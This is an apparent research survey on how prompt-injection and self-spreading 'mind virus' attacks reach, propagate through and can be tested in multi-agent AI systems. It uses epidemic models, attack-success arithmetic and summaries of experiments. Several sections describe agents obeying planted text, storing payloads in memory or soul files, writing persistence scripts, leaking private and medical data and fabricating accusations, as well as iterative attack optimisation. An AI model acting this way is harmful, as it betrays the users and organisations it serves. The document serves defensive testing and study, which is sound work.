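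Such an experiment would show only how likely an agent is to obey a text that has reached it. An attacker also has to get the text to the agent, and the pathways differ most in this step.

### A hundred pages or one foothold

An example with invented numbers shows how much access matters. Suppose an attacker puts a false account number on a supplier's web page. In any one purchasing run, the reader has a 0.3 chance of opening the page. If it does, it has a 0.2 chance of following the planted text. The planner then has a 0.5 chance of relaying the new account, and the executor a 0.6 chance of paying into it. The chance that one run ends in a bad payment is

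$$
0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.018,
$$

or less than 2%. Now suppose that 100 companies with similar teams each do one such run. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one bad payment is

$$
1 - (1 - 0.018)^{100} \approx 0.84.
$$

The attacker can be fairly confident of succeeding somewhere but has almost no idea where, and the timing is just as uncertain. At one run per day, the first success would take 56 days on average, with about a 90% chance of falling between day 3 and day 165.

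A second attacker already controls the reader in one company. The planner has a 0.4 chance of accepting the reader's claim about a new account, and the executor again has a 0.6 chance of paying. One message therefore succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and at least one of five independent messages with probability

$$
1 - (1 - 0.24)^5 \approx 0.75.
$$

This attacker can also wait until a large invoice is due. But if an attacker captures a reader only 1% of the time, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.01 × 0.75, or 0.75%.

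The 0.7% covers one company and the 84% covers 100, so comparing them directly would be unfair. An attacker who tried to capture the reader at all 100 companies, with the same odds at each, would have a 53% chance of causing at least one bad payment.

| Attacker's aim | Altered web page | Foothold not yet obtained | Foothold already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad payment at one chosen company | 1.8% | 0.7% | 75% |
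| A bad payment at any of 100 companies | 84% | 53% | – |

The first row assumes one run for the web page and five messages for the foothold. The page is the better choice against a chosen company unless the attacker has more than a 2.4% chance of capturing the reader. One altered page may also be enough for all 100 companies, whereas 100 footholds would probably require 100 separate break-ins.

An attack that is very hard to time or aim can still be likely to succeed somewhere. A company that measures a 1.8% success rate on its own team of agents might reasonably tolerate the risk of a single run, but a bank or software vendor that serves thousands of such teams should expect successful attacks regularly.

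### When attempts succeed or fail together

These calculations are correct only if the attempts are independent, and often they are not. The 100 companies may all use the same model, and *BackdoorAgent* showed that models can differ sharply in how they respond to a given attack.

Suppose, then, that the 0.2 chance of following the planted text describes uncertainty about the model and not about each run. There is a one-in-five chance that the model is susceptible, in which case it always follows the text, and otherwise it never does. If it is susceptible, each run succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09. The chance of at least one bad payment among the 100 companies becomes

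$$
0.2 \times \left[1 - (1 - 0.09)^{100}\right] \approx 0.20.
$$

The attacker's chance of any success has fallen from 84% to 20%. The average number of bad payments is still 1.8, but most of the time there are none, and one time in five there are about nine. An attacker or defender who knew the average and assumed independence would forecast badly, because they would expect frequent small losses instead of occasional large ones.

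Repeated messages to one planner can also share a weakness. If the planner either believes the reader about new bank accounts or never does, then the 0.4 applies once to all five messages:

$$
0.4 \times \left[1 - (1 - 0.6)^5\right] \approx 0.40.
$$

That is well below the earlier 75%. An attacker who sees the planner's replies can recover some of the difference by trying another story, but failed messages may expose the attacker. If the five attempts are independent but each failure carries a 10% risk of ending the attack, the 75% falls to about 65%.

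Footholds can be correlated too. The 1% might be the chance that all 100 companies use agent software with the same exploitable flaw. The chance of at least one bad payment would then be about 1% instead of 53%, but the flaw would give the attacker a foothold in every company at once.

If the 100 companies ran many different models, an attacker with one planted text would be more likely to find at least one victim but less likely to find many. Each company's own risk would still be 1.8%, which is mostly what a single company cares about. An insurer that covers all 100 would probably prefer that they use different models.

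## How far can the spread and timing of an attack be predicted?

The 100 companies in the last example could all fall for the same altered page, but none passed the attack on to another. When victims do pass it on, the total number of victims depends mainly on how many others each one infects. An agent counts as infected here if it has taken up the attacker's payload and will pass it to other agents.

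### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, *R*, for the average number of others that one infected individual infects. If an infected agent meets *c* uninfected agents and infects each with probability *p*, then

$$
R = c\,p.
$$

If an attack starts from one agent and *R* is 1.5, it causes an average of 1.5 infections in the first generation, 2.25 in the second and about 58 in the tenth. If *R* is 0.5, the average in the tenth generation is about 0.001. An attack therefore tends to grow when *R* is above 1 and to die out when it is below 1.

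A single *R* treats all agents alike, but a planner that writes to many agents can infect more of them than a reader that reports only to the planner. Matsuoka handles this with a matrix *B*, in which the entry *B*ᵢⱼ is the expected number of new infections of kind *i* that one agent of kind *j* causes. If the list *x*ₙ gives the expected number of newly infected agents of each kind in generation *n*, then

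$$
x_{n+1} = B\,x_n.
$$

After a few generations the mix of kinds settles down, and each generation is larger or smaller than the last by a fixed factor. This factor is the spectral radius of the matrix, ρ(*B*), which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Early spread grows when it exceeds 1. For two kinds of agent it is

$$
\rho(B) = \frac{B_{11}+B_{22}}{2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{B_{11}-B_{22}}{2}\right)^2 + B_{12}B_{21}}.
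$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that many purchasing teams exchange messages. An infected reader infects 0.5 other readers and 0.3 planners on average, while an infected planner infects 1.2 readers and 0.4 other planners. An attack that could spread only among readers, or only among planners, would die out. But the two groups reinfect each other, and the spectral radius is

$$
0.45 + \sqrt{0.0025 + 0.36} \approx 1.05.
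$$

If one reader is infected at the start, the expected number of new infections is 0.80 in the first generation, then 0.88, 0.92, 0.97 and 1.02 in the next four. A defender who measured only the first generation would wrongly conclude that the attack was dying out.

Matsuoka's example also has two classes of agent, each with a within-class term below 1. Feedback between the classes raises the spectral radius to 1.092, so infections double about every eight generations. Isolating the agents from outside and limiting what persists between sessions reduces the spectral radius to 0.381. At that rate, 100 newly infected agents would lead to about 38 infections in the next generation, then 15, then 6.

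The inputs to this example are assumed, not measured, and Matsuoka calls the calculation synthetic. It shows how an attack could sustain itself and how controls could stop it, but not whether any real network is above the threshold. Small errors in the inputs could also reverse the forecast. If every true matrix entry were 9% lower than assumed, the spectral radius would fall just below 1 and the attack would eventually die out.

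An attack with a low reproduction number can still have many victims. Matsuoka points out that an attacker can hide a dormant rule in a widely used model or plugin. *R* is then zero because the rule does not spread between agents, yet one trigger could activate it in thousands of them.

### Six coding agents and a chain of brief meetings

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how readily language models spread ideas to one another through ordinary conversation. They studied ideas that lead an agent to adopt them and then to persuade other agents to adopt them too.

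In the first experiment, six agents shared a programming project, and each had 30 turns. One agent started with a system prompt that made it hold a belief and try to spread it, and its only tool was sending messages. The researchers had another language model revise these prompts over several generations and kept the prompts whose beliefs spread best. At the end, the other agents received a warning that their context was about to be wiped and had a last chance to write in their memory files. An agent counted as infected only if its file clearly advocated the belief.

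Two of the beliefs were mostly harmless (concern for the welfare of whales and of AI systems), and two were harmful (the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans). The harmless beliefs generally spread across the models tested, although DeepSeek V3.2 failed to record the one about AI welfare in its memory. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Infected agents rarely did anything seriously harmful. In only one of 20 trials of AI supremacy with Gemini, agents sent a command to the cloud provider's internal server, though they more often wrote scripts to make the belief persist.

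Far fewer agents adopted the belief when the first agent could message only one teammate, who could message the rest, than when it could message everyone. This was because the belief usually failed to spread from that teammate to the others. Part of the drop may be due to the prompts, which the researchers had selected for success in the layout where the first agent could message everyone.

The second experiment was a chain of brief meetings. Two agents met for ten turns each, and then the system wiped their contexts and kept only their files. One file, the soul file, held the agent's standing instructions and became part of its system prompt whenever it started up. Each infected agent then met new, uninfected ones. The researchers tested beliefs again, along with four payloads that called for an action: writing an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly altering a programming tool,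 deleting a user's files, and running an unknown installation script.

For the action payloads, the chance of passing on the infection depended on where the agent had stored it:

| Infected agent | Share of later infected agents | Infects the next agent | Doesn't pass it on | Next agent doesn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Payload in soul file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
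| Payload in another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Weighting the two lower rows by their shares gives an average infection probability of about 50% after the first hop. By the formula above, the attack would then grow only if each infected agent met more than two uninfected ones. After the small early drop, the rate stayed roughly level from hop to hop. However, these figures are for the best payloads the researchers found when searching for ones that survived five hops, so an attacker's first attempt would probably do much worse.

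Resistance in the coding team did not reliably predict resistance in the chain. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had both rejected AI supremacy, but they were about equally susceptible to the action payloads. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted both. Even when its own soul file contained the payload, Sonnet refused to spread it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its soul file was empty.

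The rates also depended on the agents' circumstances. Agents with no task and no defined role were the easiest to infect. A programming task reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents worked on it and failed to pass the payload on. Agents were more suspicious when the researchers described the connection as a social network.

The most effective change was adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the soul file. It stopped the action payloads completely, and warned agents often persuaded infected ones to remove the payload. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to defeat the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5 with more than 150 payloads over 15 generations, but none spread beyond one hop. Their search tended to produce payloads with explicit instructions to spread, which the warning describes, so a subtler payload might still succeed.

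Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for this kind of spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In posts collected up to March 2026, they found about 2,000 apparent attempts by some 400 authors. In most cases, a few accounts had written nearly all the related posts, and activity ended soon after those accounts stopped posting. The researchers concluded that probably none of the attempts had spread from agent to agent.

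### Spread through shared files

An attack can also spread between agents that never exchange messages. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each simulated person had a personal assistant with a private memory, and people shared files for work or home life. An assistant that read a poisoned report could store the payload in its memory and later write it into another document. If a second person's assistant read that document, it could store the payload and pass it on in the same way.

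In the main version of the attack, infected assistants also sent their new documents to the attacker's server, which added a full copy of the attack text and sent them back. The assistant therefore had to remember only the attacker's goal and a short instruction to use the server. The researchers tested this in 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, starting each run with one poisoned file:

| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs reaching hop 1 | Runs reaching hop 2 | Runs reaching hop 4 | Estimated chance of each further hop |
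|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% | 98% |

The last column corrects for attacks that might have gone further if the simulation had lasted longer. The correction matters most for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because the simulation cut short 65 of its 69 runs.

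The researchers followed 1,473 infected agents for up to 15 time steps and found no measurable loss of the payload from memory. Infected assistants copied it into new documents less reliably, reproducing the attacker's false belief in 69% of the documents they wrote and the exact instruction for spreading it in 55%. This unreliable copying limited the spread more than readers' resistance did. Assistants that read an infected document adopted the attacker's goal 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the documents that uninfected assistants read were infected.

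Without the attacker's server, copying errors built up. When the researchers tested this version on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack reached a second hop in 30% of runs and a third in 12%. The main problem was that assistants omitted the payload. Those infected directly by the original file left it out of 32% of their documents, and those one or two hops further on left it out of about 65%. The figures for the later hops are based on few documents, and these results can't be compared directly with the main ones because the model was different.

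Payloads with more dangerous goals spread less far. When the payload asked assistants to, for example, weaken a security control or leak data, the share of runs reaching the fourth hop fell from 24% to 8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 76% to 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attacker who tested with a harmless payload would therefore overestimate how far a harmful one would spread.

### Testing a forecast against larger groups

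The researchers also ran each model in three groups of 30 assistants, with three poisoned files per group, and estimated the reproduction number from the order in which assistants read one another's files. These results allow a rough test of how well *R* predicts the size of an outbreak. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and a share *s* starts out infected, a standard formula for the final infected share *z* is

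$$
z = 1 - (1-s)\,e^{-Rz}.
$$

Three of the 30 assistants received a poisoned file at the start, so *s* is about 0.1. The forecasts below apply the formula to the early value of *R*:

| Model | *R*, infected by step 15 | *R*, infected in steps 16–30 | Forecast final share | Actual final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | 58% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 85% | 77–97% |
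| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 70% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 71% | 90–100% |

The forecast is close for two models and much too low for the other two. One likely reason is that the researchers could measure *R* only when the number of uninfected assistants was already falling, which lowers the estimate. Each early value of *R* is also based on only 19 to 30 infected assistants. Kimi-K2.6's value is high partly because one assistant infected 19 others.

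This unevenness was common. Across all the large groups, 53% of infected assistants infected no one, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69% of the infections. One document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps and, counting the infections that followed, accounted for 22 of the 30 in its group.

The best-connected assistants were usually infected earlier, mostly because they had earlier and more frequent turns, but they were no more likely to be infected in the end. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected and 92% of the others became infected. When the researchers pooled the models in the 36 smaller groups, the proportion of assistants infected had almost no correlation with general measures of network shape, such as size, density and the number of sharing partners.

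That seems to conflict with the coding team's result, where a single connection stopped most of the spread. But in each of the smaller groups, a chain of shared files led from the first infected assistant to all the others. A company can reasonably predict that a bottleneck will slow an attack, but it can't yet rank two ordinary, well-connected teams by their network diagrams.

### An average outbreak and a single one

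Even an accurate average can be a poor predictor of what will happen in one company. For GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6, the share of infected assistants ranged from none to all across groups that had similar workloads but differed in who shared which documents.

Chance matters too, especially at the start. An attack that begins with one agent dies out if every agent it infects starts a chain that also dies out. Let *q* be the probability of this in a large population. With the pattern of uneven spread that epidemiologists commonly assume,

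$$
q = \left(1 + \frac{R(1-q)}{k}\right)^{-k},
$$

where a small *k* means that a few agents do most of the spreading. Pooling the four models, *Share-Borne AI Virus* estimates *R* at 1.66 for early infections and *k* at 0.79. These values give a *q* of about 64%. If infections were instead distributed purely at random, with the same *R*, *q* would be about 33%.

Although the average outbreak grows, most attacks with a single starting point would die out. Starting an attack at three unrelated points would reduce the chance that it dies out from all of them to about 26%. The simulations can't confirm these figures, because the researchers designed the large groups so that attacks wouldn't die out easily.

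Forecasts also become less certain with each hop. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that they calculated each hop's margin of error as if the previous hop's result were fixed, so the true variation at later hops is probably larger than their charts show.

### An address that came back after 46 hours

*R* is the number of infections per generation, but a generation can last minutes or months. With an *R* of 1.5, the tenth generation averages 58 new infections whether it arrives after ten days or ten months. In the groups of 30, the median time between an assistant's infection and the infections it caused was 10 time steps. This delay depended mostly on how often users gave their assistants work.

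An attack can also pause for long enough to seem over. In one of those groups, infections traced to one of the poisoned files stopped for 23 time steps. Then five more assistants became infected because infected documents were still circulating.

Emergence AI's experiment with eight virtual cities of ten agents each produced a similar delay. Inc. Russia reports that seven cities each ran on a single model and the eighth on a mixture. Most of the cities ran for 16 days. The researchers attacked in three waves between the fourth and seventh days. They first sent the agents a link to a malicious page from an unknown sender, then a similar message that seemed to come from another resident, and finally a message with the malicious instructions in its text.

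Agents in all seven cities that faced the attack recognised it and warned others. Some still interacted with the malicious content, and several stored it in long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried to open the malicious link again about 46 hours after the attack had ended, so a check the next day would have missed it. This single case shows that an agent can return to a stored link without further action by the attacker, but not how often this happens.

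*Emergence World* (2026), which describes a platform for long simulations of this kind, argues that researchers should observe whether a compromise spreads and how the population recovers, as well as whether one agent resists. In the eight-city experiment, the attackers could choose when to expose the agents but not how long a false belief would last, and recovery times varied widely. On the tenth day, every agent saw a forged memo claiming that people were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. Agents in the DeepSeek city published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, although the false story continued to circulate. Agents in the Claude city took two days.

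Like the poisoned catalogue, other attacks have a built-in delay. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), an agent may store a rule from a poisoned document as if it were the user's preference, then leak personal information during a later task. *Bad Memory* (2026) compares this to stored cross-site scripting, in which a website saves a hostile script and later delivers it to visitors.

Forecasting such an attack means forecasting several events. *MemHarmBench* (2026) separately measures whether an agent keeps the rule and whether it applies the rule in a later session. It is also uncertain when the trigger will appear. Suppose an agent has stored a rule and will always apply it, but the trigger has only a 1% chance of appearing on any day. The chance of harm is about 7% in the first week and 97% over a year. A defender who tested the system for a week would probably see no harm,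 but that would be little evidence about the risk over a year.

### When the attack or the population changes

Agents that reword a payload can change what it does without stopping its spread. In the chain of meetings, some beliefs faded over successive hops while the infection rate held steady. One payload first promoted the dominance of the American technology industry, but by the later hops the agents were warning one another about their dependence on a particular type of computer hardware and operating system. An attacker could have correctly predicted how many agents this payload would infect without predicting its effect. The payloads that kept their meaning longest included instructions to copy them word for word.

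*R* also depends on the share of agents that are still uninfected. An initial *R* of 2 falls to about 1 once half the agents are infected. If the company then doubles the number of agents by adding clean ones, three quarters are uninfected and *R* rises to about 1.5. New agents that inherit their parents' contexts, as some do in OpenClaw, may be infected from the start.

Agents can also disappear before an attack. All ten agents in Emergence AI's Grok city ran out of energy on the fourth day, so they never faced the first attack. An infected assistant whose memory has been cleared can be infected again if it reads another infected file.

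### What the attacker can forecast and the defender can't

An attacker can practice on copies of the victim's model. To develop the file-borne attack, the researchers had an AI agent propose versions of the text, test them in simulated groups and revise them after each failure. GPT-OSS-120B took 109 test runs and less than $2 in model calls, while GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 runs and about $199. The resulting text then worked on goals and groups not used to develop it.

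Rehearsal is less useful if the real setting differs from the simulated one. When Papadopoulos and colleagues moved payloads from the coding team to the chain of meetings, two infected no agents, and three spread for ten hops but only weakly conveyed the beliefs they carried. On a simulated social network, their method found no payload that spread through posts alone. They got one to spread moderately well only by having the installation script overwrite the agent's soul file directly.

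An attacker may be able to update the forecast during a real attack. Between 96% and 100% of the assistants infected through shared files sent at least one document to the attacker's server, so the attacker could use the arriving documents to estimate how far the infection had spread. A company that monitored uploads could see the same traffic, but it would first have to distinguish it from ordinary use of outside services.

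The company can forecast exposure better than an outsider can, because it can find out which files its agents share, how often they read them and when new agents will join.

A company that tries to attack its own agents and fails can also underestimate the risk if it stops testing too early. After about 570 test runs against GPT-5.6 Luna, the search reached a second assistant only about 10% of the time. The rate then stayed near zero for roughly another 1,500 runs before climbing past 50%. The researchers stopped a similar search on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of its cost, when the rate was about 20%. A defender who stopped testing Luna at that point would have seen a lower rate than Grok's and missed the later rise.

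## How should a system be tested for each pathway?

A company can test how its agents respond to an attack by attacking them in a copy of the system with fake bank accounts and harmless payloads. To test the environment pathway, it plants text or a trigger where the agents might come across it. To test the message pathway, it takes over an agent or a link between agents. Both tests need comparison runs with the same tasks and no attack, because agents sometimes cause harm unprompted.

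### Planting text in the environment

Many current tests build on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workspace. It combines 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. A program checks the final state of the simulation, for example whether money has moved. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

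AgentDojo measures how often an agent completes ordinary tasks without an attack, how often it completes them under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. In 2024, the attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best-performing agents. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well. A low attack success rate is therefore reassuring only if the agent also performs well on ordinary tasks.

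AgentDojo places the planted text where the task will lead the agent to read it, so it measures how often the agent obeys the text but not how likely the agent is to encounter it. A company needs to know both. It can first let its agents do ordinary work and log which outside pages, files and fields they open. Then it can put a harmless marker in those places to see whether the text reaches the model intact. Next, it can show the agent the attack directly and count how often the agent obeys. Finally, it can do some complete runs, in which nothing forces the agent to find the text, to check whether these separate estimates together give a realistic overall risk.

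The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives useful rules for choosing where to plant text. The security company Gray Swan took 85 records of real work by coding agents and personal agents, and planted text only in places that any outsider could reasonably reach and that could hold text of any length. It then replayed each record from that point with the model under test. The report advises caution in comparing models, because a model may behave unexpectedly when it continues another model's work and because Gray Swan had trained its attacking agent against Claude models. The length rule excludes short fields, such as a payment reference, which a company should test separately.

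The tester should also vary the position of the planted text, which mattered in Mou and colleagues' experiments. Rashidi varied how many tool results the agent read before it reached the planted text in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026). In 460 trials on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku, position had the largest effect of the factors tested, and 67% of the successful attacks came through the first tool result. Allowing the agent three, five or seven turns made no difference.

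Extra turns within a task are no substitute for watching the system after the task ends. One agent in Emergence AI's cities went back to a malicious link 46 hours after the attack. If a trigger has a chance *h* of appearing on any day, a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it must watch for

$$
T \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-h)}
$$

days. For a 1% daily chance, that is 299 days. A simulation can shorten the wait by moving the clock forward and giving the team a year's invoices in a week. If a run ends quietly, the tester should record "no harm within 30 days", for example, and not "safe".

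### The same text in two places

Sakib and colleagues tested how much the location of the attacker's text affects the result. They gave 13 models a tool that the attacker controlled and put the same text either in the tool's output or in its description. The tasks, the attacker's goals and the success checks came from AgentDojo and stayed the same. Both locations belong to the environment pathway, because the agent reads a tool's description but doesn't receive it as a message from another agent.

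| Model | Text in tool output | Text in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Average of all 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% |

Testing only tool outputs would favor Gemini 3 Flash over GPT-4.1, but testing only descriptions would favor GPT-4.1. The order changed in 35 of the 78 pairs of models. For most models, however, testing only outputs understated the risk only slightly. The median difference from the higher of the two attack success rates was 1.4 percentage points. The mean was 9.1 points, mostly because of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4.

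The researchers also tried to predict which place would be riskier on an unfamiliar set of tasks, using each model's results on three of AgentDojo's four task sets to predict the fourth. They were right in 76.9% of 52 cases (95% confidence interval 59.6% to 92.3%). Their detailed results show that always choosing the tool output would have been right about 65% of the time, so the improvement was modest. The method was correct on all four task sets for seven models and wrong on all four for Qwen3-32B. It also did not generalize to models from an unfamiliar provider.

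Llama 3.3 70B was more vulnerable through outputs in the main experiment, but more vulnerable through descriptions in a small follow-up outside AgentDojo. Direct testing takes relatively little work, since trying both places on just five pairs of tasks and attacks identified the riskier place about as well as the results from the other task sets did.

Sakib and colleagues then tested three defences on three models doing banking tasks:

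| Defence | Attacks through output | Attacks through description | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Marking tool output as data (spotlighting) | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Withholding some tools from the agent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request helped against attacks through outputs but not through descriptions. Spotlighting reduced attacks through outputs by only 0.7 percentage points, although the paper's introduction describes the reduction as substantial. Withholding tools blocked every attack, but the agent then completed less than half as much ordinary work. All the main results come from one style of attack text, so another style could produce a different ranking of models or defences.

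### Taking over an agent or a link

A test of the message pathway should vary which agent the attacker controls, which agent it targets, how many rounds the attacker has, and how the agents are connected. Even the purchasing team has up to 54 combinations, with three possible attackers, two possible targets for each, three limits on the number of rounds and three networks. Running each combination 50 times would take up to 2,700 runs, and the results would still be imprecise. An attack that succeeds in 10 of 50 runs could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 11% to 33%.

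Testers should try each combination a few times, then concentrate on the most harmful ones. The final figures should come from new runs, because the highest of many noisy results is usually an overestimate.

Changing the network often changes other things. If the company lets the reader write directly to the executor, it removes a hop but also the planner's chance to object. Yang and colleagues recommend changing one feature at a time where possible, and otherwise reporting everything that changed.

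The tester should also replace the malicious agent with an honest one, and then with one that makes ordinary mistakes. Comparing sabotage with ordinary mistakes shows how much damage the malicious agent does by influencing other agents. *TAMAS* did not separate this damage from the damage done by the malicious agent's own poor work.

The tester can record the team's state after every round, so a five-round run also shows the results after one round and after three. But an attacking agent that expects five rounds may use the first to gain trust. To measure what it can do in a single round, the tester has to tell it that it has only one.

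### Taking the link away

To find out whether an attack depends on the group, Yang and colleagues propose keeping the attack and removing the relation between the agents. If the harm stays about the same, it is inherited, as with the altered invoice. If it shrinks, the interaction was amplifying it. If it disappears, it arose only from the combination. The effect of a link is

$$
\Delta = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{link}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no link}).
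$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an altered web page leads the purchasing team to make a bad payment in 30% of runs. When a single agent with the same tools does all the work, it makes the bad payment in 10% of runs. Dividing the work among several agents then accounts for the other 20 percentage points.

The test can mislead if the tester only disconnects the reader. The planner then receives no prices and orders nothing, so the harm disappears because the work has stopped. The tester should also supply the missing information another way, for example by letting the planner open the page itself, and check that the team still completes its ordinary tasks.

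Some harms, such as collusion or a rigged vote, require more than one agent. For these, Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the group intact and varying the relation being tested, as *MESA* does when it interferes with one link at a time.

Few researchers make these comparisons. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations, of which 21 studied harms a lone agent could also cause. Only six of those 21 included a comparison with a lone agent. An overlapping group of 36 studied harms that exist only between agents, and only 12 of those included a comparison focused on the relation between agents.

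The audit also found that 42 of the 44 works kept the same agents throughout, while the other two allowed limited creation of new ones. Twenty works recorded full logs, but only one of those mapped which events depended on which. A log might show that the reader opened a page, the planner saved a note and the executor made a payment. To find out whether the page caused the payment, the tester has to replay the run with the page changed.

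### Attacks on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, had already been working together for weeks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, became active every few minutes, and could post in a forum, send messages, trade and make payments.

In one attack, the testers sent a single agent a message asking it to return private data and forward the request. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed data and chose the next recipient. It circulated for more than 12 minutes, used over 100 model calls, and stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

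In another test, the testers manipulated an agent into accusing a second agent of suspicious behaviour. Forty-two agents posted 299 comments on the accusation, and some of these agents invented evidence to support it. The testers also created three accounts that vouched for one another. Many agents gave these accounts private information, although some refused.

The testers obtained medical information by asking one agent to question another. The first agent turned their short request into its own friendly questionnaire, and the target disclosed its user's medical schedule and other details over five messages. Nothing in the exchange showed who had made the original request.

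The agents' established relationships and reputations make this exercise more realistic than most simulations, but Microsoft Research describes each case without success rates or control conditions. It says that testing agents in isolation could not reproduce any of the attacks. That is obviously true of a message that spreads from agent to agent, but less obvious for the attack involving medical information. The testers could have asked the target directly to see whether using a go-between made any difference.

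The attacks also prompted a discussion on the platform, and one agent wrote a statement of privacy principles that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Because earlier attempts on a live system can affect later ones, testers who want comparable runs should restore a saved copy of the agents, including their memories, before each attempt.

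### What to record

A yes-or-no result for each run measures only part of an attacker's control. The tester needs a record for each of the five questions about control:

| Question | What to record | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| What happens? | The intended act, every tool call, and the final state of accounts and files | How often the attacker's exact goal occurs, and how often some other harm does |
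| Who does it? | Which agents read, passed on and acted on the text | How often the intended agent acts |
| When? | The times of planting, reading and acting | The range of delays, and how often the act falls within the attacker's chosen period |
| How widely? | Every agent, memory, file and account affected | The average number affected, and the largest |
| Can it be stopped? | When the attacker or the company tries to stop the attack, and every harmful act afterwards | The harm after that point, and what remains after a clean-up |

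Tests should count an agent that refuses a harmful request separately from one that tries to comply but lacks permission. The harmful action fails either way, but the second agent becomes dangerous if someone later gives it more access.

It also helps to record whether the user could have noticed the attack. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) calls a successful attack covert if the agent's final reply shows no trace of it. Whether an attack was covert depended on whether the agent returned to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's instruction.

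To measure predictability, the tester needs forecasts written before the runs begin. One forecaster should know only what the attacker would know, and another should have the company's information about roles, permissions and logs. For yes-or-no outcomes, the tester can use the Brier score to compare their forecasts with the results. For timing and reach, each forecaster can give a range meant to contain the result 90% of the time, and the tester can check how often it does.

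### Why one attempt is not enough

An attacker who can send one altered invoice can usually send another. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports an attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%.

VentureBeat reports a larger rise with repeated attempts for the older Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

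A tester can't work out the long-run rate from the rate for one attempt, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If attempts in situation *i* succeed independently with probability *p*ᵢ, the share of *N* situations in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$
S(k) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^k.
$$

Suppose an attempt has a 5% chance of success, averaged across situations. If every situation has that chance, ten attempts succeed at least once in 40% of situations. If one situation in ten has a 50% chance and the rest have none, the figure is only 10%. The chance for Opus 4.6 also seems to have varied between situations. If it had been 17.8% everywhere, just 15 independent attempts would have succeeded at least once about 95% of the time.

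Attackers can also learn from failure. *IterInject* (2026) tested, on four models with 248 cases each, a program that revised its attack text after each failed attempt. The original text worked in 19 of the 992 cases (2%), and with revisions the attack worked in 635 (64%).

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared two ways of automating attacks on 80 pairs of tasks and attackers' goals from AgentDojo. The first uses the target model's internal calculations to adjust the attack text one word fragment at a time. In the second, one language model writes attacks, another scores the target's responses, and the most promising attacks go on to the next round. The second method needed no access to the target's internals, yet on the small open model Qwen3-4B it succeeded in 45% of runs, compared with 24% for the first.

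Against GPT-5, the better method succeeded in only 4.7% of runs, but within four attempts it succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs. Each attempt produced a text that the researchers ran six times, so each pair had up to 24 runs. If every run had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 24 runs would have produced at least one success on more than two thirds of the pairs. The successes were therefore concentrated in certain pairs.

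A version that tailored the text to each pair had almost the same success rate per run, 4.5%, but affected only about 14% of the pairs. Reporting only the rate per run would have hidden this difference.

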